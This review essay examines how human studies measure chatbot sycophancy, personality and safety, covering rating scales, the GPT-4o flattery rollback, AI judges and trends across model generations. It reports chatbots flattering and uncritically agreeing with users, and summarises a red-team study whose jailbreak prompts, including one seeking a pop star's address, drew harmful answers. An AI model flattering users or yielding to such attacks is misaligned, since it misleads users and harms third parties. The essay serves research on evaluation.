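People might judge praise more soberly when it is meant for someone else. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for people who read someone else's conversation with a chatbot. The researchers started with 30 statements based on earlier research and dictionary definitions, then reduced them to eight over two studies of 291 people each. They checked the eight-statement version in a third study of 295 people.

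In the second and third studies, the conversations came from chatbots that the researchers had told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Raters scored each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Factor analysis sorted the statements into three groups, shown here with the results of the second study.

| Factor | What the statements covered | Flattering chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Correlation with trust |
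|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | supported the user's viewpoint; did not disagree; did not question assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness | excessive flattery; eagerness to please; trying to get into the user's good graces | 3.82 | 2.17 | −0.26 |
| Excitement | enthusiasm about the conversation; excitement about engaging with the user | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.24 |

Onlookers clearly noticed the difference between the chatbots, and the third study found the same pattern. Onlookers trusted a chatbot less if it seemed grovelling and more if it seemed enthusiastic, while agreement made no difference. Because these effects largely cancelled out, the overall sycophancy score had almost no relation to trust (−0.08). A study that asked only one general question about sycophancy would have missed them.

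Agreement is the most worrying of the three because it can leave a user with a false belief or a bad plan, yet onlookers did not judge the chatbot more harshly for it. Sun and Wang studied a similar contrast in conversations about self-driving cars. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), people often recognised excessive flattery, but a chatbot that shifted its opinion towards theirs in a neutral tone could seem more authentic.

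The scale has some problems with construct validity. A chatbot that supports a user gets a high score for uncritical agreement even when the user is right. Rehani and colleagues designed the scale to work without a correct answer, so it can be used for conversations about relationships, but it doesn't distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement. They also dropped the statements about sincerity because those caused statistical problems, even though several of the dictionaries they consulted define sycophancy as insincere praise.

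Rehani and colleagues then had three AI judges apply the scale to 838 conversations. The judges' ratings separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people's did, but not always in the same way. People rated the flattering chatbot only about 0.4 points higher for excitement, while the AI judges rated it about 2 points higher. The judges may have detected enthusiasm that people missed. They may also have had a halo effect of their own, rating a chatbot higher on everything once they had classified it as flattering.

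Rehani and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is less visible to the person receiving it than to onlookers, but they didn't ask the users, so these studies can't show whether onlookers notice what users miss. The other evidence is consistent with their suspicion. Agreement did not increase onlookers' trust, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a model more when it took their side. But the studies used different conversations and questions, so a direct comparison would need the user and an onlooker to rate the same conversation.

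### Are people simply fooled?

Maier and colleagues' results suggest that people can notice a model's sycophancy and still trust the model. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the model as more sycophantic than human advisers (5.68 against 4.81). They also rated it as more trustworthy (5.64 against 4.35), more rational and more convincing.

The questions about sycophancy asked whether the advice matched the participant's initial opinion, whether the adviser had reassured them about their plan, and whether the adviser had disagreed. People who answered yes, yes and no had noticed that the adviser agreed with them, but hadn't necessarily decided that the agreement was undeserved. Those who perceived more agreement thought the adviser was less manipulative (a correlation of about −0.4 for both the model and human advisers). This is understandable, since people usually think of manipulation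 as an attempt to change their minds.

Agreement probably explains only a little of the extra trust in the model. Among people advised by the model, the correlation between perceived sycophancy and trust was 0.22. The model also gave more facts about the charity, gave more reasons for its suggestions and wrote eight times as much, which are all sensible grounds for trusting an adviser more.

The model's advice also didn't clearly change how much of the money people gave. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. The data are compatible with the model's advice changing the average gift by anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, compared with no advice.

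If an adviser endorses what someone already planned to do, that person has no reason to change their plan, so even a precise finding of no change wouldn't show that people had resisted flattery. The model did seem to adapt to the people it advised. When Maier and colleagues asked it about the decision outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Cheng and colleagues found a large effect on judgement partly because half of their participants faced a critic, whereas hardly anyone in Maier's study did.

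In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. Jason Lee (2026) describes the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It's people who choose the AI that agrees"). People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

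The validating chatbot did not come first for learning, which suggests that a pleasant impression did not raise every rating. People seem able to distinguish an enjoyable conversation from one that makes them think when asked about both. But people can feel they have learned something without learning it, and Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that ordinary models usually take the user's side.

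The mistake people make is probably about what agreement means. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that he was right in an argument with his sister. A frank friend would take his side 90% of the time if he was right and 20% of the time if he was wrong. If the friend takes his side, the probability that he was right becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.82$$

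A sycophantic model might take his side 95% of the time if he was right and 85% of the time if he was wrong. Its agreement should raise the probability only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.85} = 0.53$$

A user who trusts a model's approval as much as a friend's will be far too confident, even if they notice that the model agreed with them. They can't discover this mistake from one conversation, because they would need to know how often the model agrees with people who are wrong. Researchers can measure that rate with a behavioural test, but not from a user's rating.

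People may also judge disagreement more harshly than agreement. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political conversations in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Rehani and colleagues cite research by Rathje and colleagues in which conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme.

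Sycophancy doesn't always harm decisions, however. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* cites a finding by Conlon and Schwardmann that AI advice made people's choices less polarised on average, even though the advice was measurably sycophantic. Advice that favours the user's opinion can still include points the user had missed.

### How OpenAI missed it

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a developer relies on users' approval. The company published two accounts of it. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

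The second explains the cause in more detail. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The company initially thought that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

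Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In user trials, OpenAI normally measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, all of which can improve when a model becomes more flattering. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

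The testers who had found the model slightly "off" were experienced staff who talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and none explicitly called the problem sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update to everyone on a Friday and monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. So people can notice flattery when it is blatant enough, even if their average ratings in a trial don't reveal it. A small number of users who find a model creepy may barely affect an average, but they are much harder to miss when they complain in public.

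OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early and comment on them.

The first post also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This should help with flattery that people grow tired of, or with advice that soon turns out badly. It would help less with the man who argued with his sister. If the model persuades him that he has nothing to apologise for, a year later he may blame her for their not speaking and be just as satisfied with the model.

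## How should a study of these qualities be designed?

OpenAI's trials of its April 2025 update measured how much people liked the model, which sycophancy can increase. To detect sycophancy, the company would have had to start from that quality and work out where it would appear and who could recognise it.

### Defining the quality and making it show

A definition is precise enough when two people who read it would count the same things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defined sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. The researchers compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. Both versions had the same instructions on tone and format, so differences in people's reactions should come from the affirmation. Because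 GPT-4o tends to validate users even when not told to, the researchers added a second AI step that removed validating phrases from the neutral version's replies.

The study must also use situations in which the quality can appear. HUMAINE's raters chose their own topics, which suits a study of everyday usefulness, but a model has little opportunity to flatter someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap. Ibrahim and colleagues offered 16 topics in which people had done or were considering something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. That design can show what flattery does when it could cause harm, but measuring how common flattery is would take a sample of ordinary conversations.

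Here is one way to match the five qualities to situations, judges and outcomes:

| Quality | Situation | Judge | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A task with a checkable result, such as fixing a household budget | The user | Whether the budget is correct, and how long it took |
| Safety | A question with a hidden danger, such as ibuprofen with warfarin | A pharmacist or doctor | What the user plans to take |
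| Personality | Several conversations, including some in which the model makes mistakes | The user | Whether the user keeps choosing the model |
| Cultural fit | A request that depends on local customs, such as fasting with low blood pressure | Several people from the culture, with differing views | Whether the user finds a safe plan they are willing to follow |
| Sycophancy | The same dispute, told from each side in turn | An onlooker with a list of behaviours to count | How often the model tells both sides they are right |

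The last column matters because even reliable ratings can miss the outcome. For *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently rated satisfaction in 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated users, and their ratings agreed well. But the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, compared with 57.3% of all the conversations, so a satisfactory rating did not indicate whether the agent had done its job.

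### The user, an onlooker or an expert?

Users are the best judges of how a conversation felt to them. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outsiders and AI models tried to identify the emotions that people had reported in their own posts. Their agreement with the people who wrote the posts ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Outsiders are more useful for judging qualities they can see in the text. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that combined ratings from several outsiders were moderately reliable for accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, but much less so for rapport and how human a chatbot seemed.

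Experts and lay people can also judge different things when they answer the same question. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers, who had all received the same instructions. The crowdworkers agreed with one another: one person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the correlations between the crowdworkers' average ratings and the experts' were only 0.01 to 0.07.

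The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on the article, but they differed between summarization systems no more than would be expected by chance, so they were useless for comparing systems, however consistent they were. This doesn't prove that the experts were right. It was also easier for the experts to agree, because they could see one another's first scores before rating again.

### When raters disagree

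Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of onlookers decided which of two conversations the user would have found more satisfying, or whether they were about the same. They agreed 47.4% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 35%, so kappa was only 0.19.

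Low agreement could mean that the raters were careless or that they had different tastes. Researchers can check by asking the same people again. If two people disagree about a model's jokes but each gives the same answers a month later, they probably have different senses of humour. If their own answers change, much of the disagreement is noise.

Ratings may be very noisy, and any study could easily check this by repeating a few questions. *AttuneBench* (2026) describes a participant who tried, weeks later, to reproduce their own judgements of a conversation. They matched 60% of their original pairwise choices, slightly less than the 64% they matched when predicting other people's. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person and one conversation.

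Researchers can also check whether a disagreement recurs in separate samples. Petrova and colleagues found that Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Careless rating would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in both countries. Averaging over more raters reduces random error, but it would have hidden this difference.

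### Can an AI judge replace the raters?

AI judges seem to work best when they count specific behaviours. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants and a language model noted which considerations came up in conversations. The assistants agreed with one another 72.9% of the time, but the model agreed with them 79.0% of the time. This is possible if the model makes fewer mistakes than they do. If each assistant is right 84% of the time and the model 93%, and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is

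$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73 \quad \text{between assistants}$$

$$0.93 \times 0.84 + 0.07 \times 0.16 \approx 0.79 \quad \text{between model and assistant}$$

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) similarly found that AI judges were generally reliable where experts were, and much more reliable than crowdworkers. The experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviours.

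General impressions are harder for AI judges to rate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and AI ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, a trait similar to sycophancy. Agreement improved when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. An AI judge might therefore rank models reasonably well even if its ratings of single answers are unreliable.

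Using several AI judges won't remove a bias they share. Mendonça and colleagues had students rate six chatbots, and every automatic judge favoured the one from Mistral, which the students ranked much lower. AI judges may also pick a winner where people see a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two AI judges called a tie in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs, while people did so in 22% of their ratings.

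An AI judge that imitates people perfectly would still miss what they miss. The two judges in *GAUGE* matched human satisfaction ratings about as closely as people matched one another, but those ratings were uninformative about success. Researchers therefore need to check an AI judge against the people whose judgement they want. Narayanan's largest AI judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so whether it "agrees with humans" depends on which group it is compared with.

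### Ratings or comparisons, and how many?

A study should ask raters which answer they prefer and then whether each one is acceptable, because a comparison alone can't show whether either model is good enough. It should also let raters choose separately among "equally good", "equally bad", "can't tell" and "didn't come up", all of which HUMAINE recorded as ties.

The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that, of the people who prefer one of two models, 55% really prefer model A. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this (the study's power), and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The standard approximation for the number of decided votes is

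$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 780$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Ties don't help to show which model people prefer, so the total has to be larger. If 10% of comparisons are ties, as for HUMAINE's overall winner, the study needs about 780/0.9, or 870 comparisons. If 65% are ties, as for trust, ethics and safety, it needs about 2,240. A 60:40 split would take only about a quarter as many.

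These figures are for one pair of models. Testing all 378 pairs of HUMAINE's 28 models separately would take about 330,000 comparisons even with few ties, so leaderboards use a statistical model to combine evidence from different pairs.

The calculation also assumes that every vote is independent. If each person makes $m$ comparisons and votes by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the total number of comparisons has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.4, so 870 comparisons become about 1,220. The study would then need about 244 people instead of 870, so asking each person for several comparisons may still be worthwhile.

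### Participants who use AI

Some participants in online studies have a chatbot answer for them. In a study of how people rate chatbots, researchers could then mistake an exchange between two models for a conversation between a person and a model.

Estimates of how often participants use AI to answer surveys vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey about drones on two recruitment sites in summer 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, judging mainly by pasted text and participants' own admissions. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found in a Prolific pilot that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

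Fully automated participants seem to be rarer, but studies disagree about how rare. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It estimated that AI agents made up 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% elsewhere, and found that differences in the quality of human answers were a much larger problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and made its detection tool, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool.

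*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and careless people might also fail some of them.

AI use can distort multiple-choice answers as well as written ones. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice questions differently from the other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms. They may have been clicking at random, but that would distort an average rating just as badly.

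Asking participants not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, though a drop that small could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful, because 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that no single check caught every AI agent, and that written answers distinguished agents from people best. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that coherence is no longer a good sign of a careful human participant.

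### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers who decide which participants to exclude after seeing the results can unintentionally change which model ranks first. Preregistration prevents this, or at least exposes it, because researchers publish their questions, exclusion rules and main analysis before collecting data.

A study that tests several qualities is more likely to find a false difference. If two models are equally good and a study tests five independent qualities at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. The chance is lower when the ratings are correlated, as HUMAINE's are. Testing each quality at the 1% level keeps the overall chance below 5%, but raises the number of decided votes needed from about 780 to 1,170. If 65% of comparisons are ties, that takes about 3,340 comparisons. Choosing one main quality in advance requires fewer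 comparisons.

Researchers can have good reasons to change a study's plan. Ibrahim and colleagues listed three departures from theirs. In one, they excluded a question from an analysis because it was asked at the start of the study about chatbots in general, while the later questions were about the participant's own chatbot. They also reported that including it led to the same conclusion.

### What one session misses

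A user's tastes and a model's behaviour can both change over several weeks. The Penn State and MIT study of how models mirror users' opinions also covered agreeableness in personal advice. According to Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the researchers collected two weeks of everyday conversations from 38 people, about 90 messages each. Four of five models were more agreeable with this history than without it.

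In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned people to them. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship.

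In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones, at about the same rate. They rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month. A study with one session would have got helpfulness about right but greatly overstated the lasting appeal of warmth.

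It would also have missed signs of attachment. People who used warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion, by about 6 points in each case. Their emotional and social health was no better. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth had no clear effect on interest in AI companions a month later.

Sycophancy seems to stay appealing for longer. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those given a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the sycophantic model felt better understood than those with the neutral one from the start, and the gap grew. They also consistently found their conversations more helpful.

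But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral model. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They found no clear effect on time spent with others, intellectual humility or how well participants felt others understood them. Still, ratings of the model itself could not have revealed the lower satisfaction. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three models for three turns each, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

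People drop out of long studies, which can bias the results if those who dislike a model are the ones who leave. About 16% of the participants who used a model didn't finish all 12 sessions, although dropout didn't differ significantly between conditions. Long studies are also too slow to run before every release, so a developer could run one occasionally to learn which first impressions fade, and give those less weight in short trials.

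## Do models get worse on these qualities as they become more capable?

On 20 December 2025, Machine Learning Street Talk published an episode with Andrew Gordon and Nora Petrova, who had both worked on Prolific's leaderboards. According to the show notes, early HUMAINE data suggest that "while AI is getting smarter, it is actually performing worse" on personality, culture and sycophancy. This claim seems to be about change from one generation of models to the next, but even a study that follows people for weeks usually tests only one generation.

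"Worse" could mean that models score lower on one quality than on another, or that they score lower on a quality than earlier models did. For example, models could score lower on personality than on helpfulness without scoring lower on personality than last year's models did.

The show notes seem to describe a decline, because they draw a contrast with AI "getting smarter". But the title of a short Prolific video, "LLMs Perform Worse on Personality and Culture According to Early HUMAINE Benchmark Findings", mentions neither a decline nor sycophancy. The show notes may present a gap between dimensions as a decline over time.

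### What Prolific has published

Only one of Prolific's two leaderboard studies, from April 2025, asked about personality and culture separately. It collected one round of ratings for six models, so it can't show a trend. Gordon wrote at the time that the leaderboard would track how people's experiences changed as new models came out. That required asking the same questions about later models, but within months Prolific switched to HUMAINE, which has different questions and no rating scale.

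One round could still show whether the more capable of the six models got lower marks for personality. But with only six models, the correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.81 to be statistically significant. The models also came from five companies and differed in many ways besides capability. Given how Prolific worded the personality question, a low mark could just mean that people found a model bland.

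HUMAINE includes many more models, but none of its five questions is specifically about personality, culture or sycophancy. The closest is about communication style, which Petrova and colleagues define as covering language, tone, personality and the right amount of detail. A model could lose on that question because it wrote too much, even if people liked its personality. The paper doesn't report any change over time on any dimension. A month after the episode, Prolific published an article about HUMAINE whose key insights are about differences between dimensions and between groups of raters, not changes over time.

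The published data can't support the claim about sycophancy in either sense, because neither study included questions about it. Scores in the April study may well have been lower for personality and culture than for helpfulness. That would fit the video's title, but it wouldn't mean that models were getting worse.

### Why a ranking can hide a decline

HUMAINE's skill scores add up to zero on each dimension, so older models' scores fall when better-liked models join the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop to fifth place by June 2026 is therefore not evidence that it got worse.

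A ranking can show that newer models are losing to older ones, which would be real evidence of a decline. To measure the size of a decline, researchers need an anchor model, an older model that they keep unchanged in every round. Here is an invented example with an anchor and two current models in each round:

| Skill on communication style | 2025 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 0.00 | +0.20 |
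| Average of the two current models | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Current models relative to the anchor | 0.00 | −0.30 |

The skills add up to zero in both rounds, but the anchor is the same model in both, so its rise from 0 to 0.20 means the 2026 models are weaker opponents than the 2025 models were. Under HUMAINE's formula, a model 0.30 below the anchor would win about 35% of the votes that weren't ties. Without the anchor, the current models would have averaged zero in both years, hiding the decline.

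An anchor also helps with rating scales, because people's standards change. Suppose the average rating of current models falls from 5.6 out of 7 in 2025 to 5.4 in 2026, while the anchor's falls from 5.5 to 5.1. The drop in the anchor's rating means that raters became stricter by about 0.4. Current models improved, because their lead over the anchor grew from 0.1 to 0.3. This correction assumes that raters' standards rose by the same amount for old and new models.

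The anchor must stay the same. Petrova and colleagues accessed their models through an online service, and a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. A model with downloadable weights is a more reliable anchor because researchers can keep their own copy.

Even an unchanged anchor becomes outdated, because it has no information about recent events. Someone who asks about last week's football will probably prefer the newer model, and the halo effect could then raise that model's personality ratings too. This bias favours newer models, so if they still lost to the anchor on personality, the result would be more convincing.

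Using several anchor models would be better than using one. If two unchanged models swapped ranks between 2025 and 2026 by more than chance would explain, the raters' tastes or the topics they chose must have changed.

### Testing the claim with HUMAINE's votes

HUMAINE's older models can partly serve as fixed anchors, although the leaderboard wasn't designed around them. Prolific adds models and votes over time, so 2025 and 2026 models appear in one ranking. Not every older model has to be compared directly with every newer one. If model A beats B and B beats C, the formula estimates how A would do against C, as long as people's preferences stay fairly stable.

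Anyone could use the public votes to estimate each model's skill on each dimension, then look up its release date and its score on an index that combines many benchmarks. For model $i$ and dimension $k$, a simple regression would be

$$\theta_{i,k} = a_k + b_k t_i + c_k C_i + e_{i,k}$$

where $\theta_{i,k}$ is the model's skill, $t_i$ its release date, $C_i$ its capability and $e_{i,k}$ whatever the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $b_k$ shows whether newer models do better or worse than older ones of equal capability, and $c_k$ shows the same for more capable models released at the same time.

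If more capable models had worse communication style, $c_k$ would be negative for that dimension. If $c_k$ were positive for communication style but larger for task performance, more capable models would be better at both, but communication style would improve more slowly. Someone who looked only at the growing gap between the two could easily mistake this slower improvement for decline.

It would be hard to separate $b_k$ from $c_k$ in the regression, because newer models are usually also more capable. If release date and capability had a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty in each coefficient would be about two thirds larger than if they were unrelated. The simple correlation between capability and communication style would have to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant with the paper's 28 models, or 0.27 with the 54 on the leaderboard in July 2026. Models from one company also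 resemble one another, so 54 models provide less evidence than 54 independent ones would, though comparing each company's models with their predecessors would help.

The results reported by Prolific and others are mixed. The four newer models that ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026 are evidence against a general decline. But raters showed no clear preference between Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4, whose overall scores in the paper had closely overlapping margins of error. A version of DeepSeek V3 from March 2025 still led on communication style after the much newer Gemini 3 Pro joined the leaderboard.

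OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra comes closest to the pattern in the show notes, because it ranked much lower on communication style than on task performance. But one model from one company isn't enough to establish a trend, and Prolific tested Terra seven months after the episode, so it can't have been part of the early data.

### Harmful answers from two generations of models

The clearest evidence of a decline comes from a study of safety, which the show notes don't list among the qualities that got worse. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from four developers with the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote the prompts to get models to help with illegal activities, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half made the same requests using an image. One prompt asked for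 a pop star's home address and told the model not to mention that it couldn't share personal information.

Trained raters, who didn't know which model had written an answer, judged its harmfulness from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). They produced 82,256 ratings in total. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in getting harmful content:

| Older and newer model | All attacks | With an image | Text only |
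|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

Attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models succeeded more often in the second generation, while attacks on the models from Mistral (Pixtral) and Alibaba (Qwen) succeeded less often. OpenAI's overall increase came entirely from attacks with images. Anthropic's newer model was still the safest of the second generation, and Mistral's was still the least safe.

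The paper gives two sets of figures for the first generation. The table uses the set in the appendix, which the researchers also used to calculate the changes they report. Elsewhere, they put GPT-4o's rate at about 7% with images and 4% without, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's below 3% in both cases. With those figures, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have become much less safe than the table suggests, and Qwen's improvement would disappear.

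The raters changed as well. Seventeen people judged the first generation of models and 12 judged the second. The second panel gave exactly 12 ratings to each of the 2,904 new answers, so it apparently didn't judge any of the old ones again. If those 12 people were stricter than the first 17, newer models would look more harmful than they were.

Ford and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between individual raters, but it can't reliably separate a stricter panel from more harmful answers unless some people rated both generations. Suppose the second panel's strictness added 9 percentage points to every model's rate. Without that increase, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have hardly changed, at 18% and 10%, while Pixtral would have improved to 46% and Qwen to 25%. If the second panel was more lenient instead, the declines were larger than they look.

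The most reliable part of the result is that two developers' models got worse while the other two got better, because a change in how strictly people rated can't easily explain that difference. Mixing a few hundred old answers in with the new ones could have settled the rest with little extra work, since a saved answer stays the same and any change in its ratings would come from the raters.

Some of the increase may come from the newer GPT and Claude models refusing far fewer requests outright, a change that many users would welcome. Raters give a refusal the lowest harm score, so a model that refuses less can score worse even if its answers are no more harmful. For example, if an older model refuses 60% of the prompts and gives a harmful answer to a quarter of the rest, attacks on it succeed 10% of the time. If its successor refuses only 20% and also gives a harmful answer to a quarter of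 the rest, attacks succeed 20% of the time.

Ford and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend treating refusal as a separate outcome. Their prompts were all attacks, so the study can't show whether the newer models also refused fewer harmless requests. If they did, the newer models might have become more helpful to ordinary users as well as to attackers.

These results don't fit a simple rule that more capable models are less safe, because the larger Pixtral model was slightly safer than the much smaller one. The study is also limited evidence about how safe models seem to their users. Its raters looked for harm in answers to other people's prompts, and a user who asked for the pop star's address might have been happy to get it.

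### Measuring a trend in sycophancy

Sycophancy can raise users' ratings, so researchers need a behavioural test to see whether it changes in newer models. They can present an old model and a new one with the same false belief or the same family argument. They also need to keep the situations and who or what scores the answers the same, because both affect the result.

Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Users may have judged the same conversations quite differently than the classifier did.

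The 9% is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show whether Claude was becoming more or less sycophantic. It also isn't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 87% approval rate, which includes deserved approval and leaves out neutral answers. Comparing the two would suggest a huge improvement that may not have happened.

Even with one classifier, an overall rate can rise because people talk about different things. Suppose Claude is sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 7% of all others. If relationships make up 10% of the conversations, the overall rate is

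$$0.10 \times 25\% + 0.90 \times 7\% = 8.8\%$$

If they make up 30%, it is

$$0.30 \times 25\% + 0.70 \times 7\% = 12.4\%$$

Claude's behaviour is the same in both cases. This could easily happen as models improve, because people may bring more personal problems to an assistant they have come to trust. Researchers can avoid the mistake by comparing rates within each topic, or by reweighting to a fixed mix of topics, much as post-stratification does for groups of people.

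Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* tests every model on the same scenarios, so Prolific could run them on older models and compare generations directly. In a typical test of sycophancy, a simulated user asks a factual question, expresses disappointment with the correct answer and presses the model to change it.

A comparison across years would need to keep the same AI judge. When three judges scored about 450 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5's scores averaged 4.06 out of 5 and GPT-5.2's averaged 3.43, although they largely agreed on which conversations were better. If Prolific had used Claude Opus 4.5 to score 2025's models and GPT-5.2 to score 2026's, it would have recorded a drop of about 0.6 points even if the models were equally good.

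There may also be too few scenarios to detect a small change in any one behaviour. Prolific aims for 32 per behaviour, but the 904 scenarios that Petrova and Burden describe cover 37 behaviours, an average of 24 each. If an old model passes 80% of 24 scenarios and a new one passes 60% of 24 others, the gap could still be due to chance. Using the same scenarios for both models makes the comparison more precise, but a change of a few percentage points would still be hard to detect.

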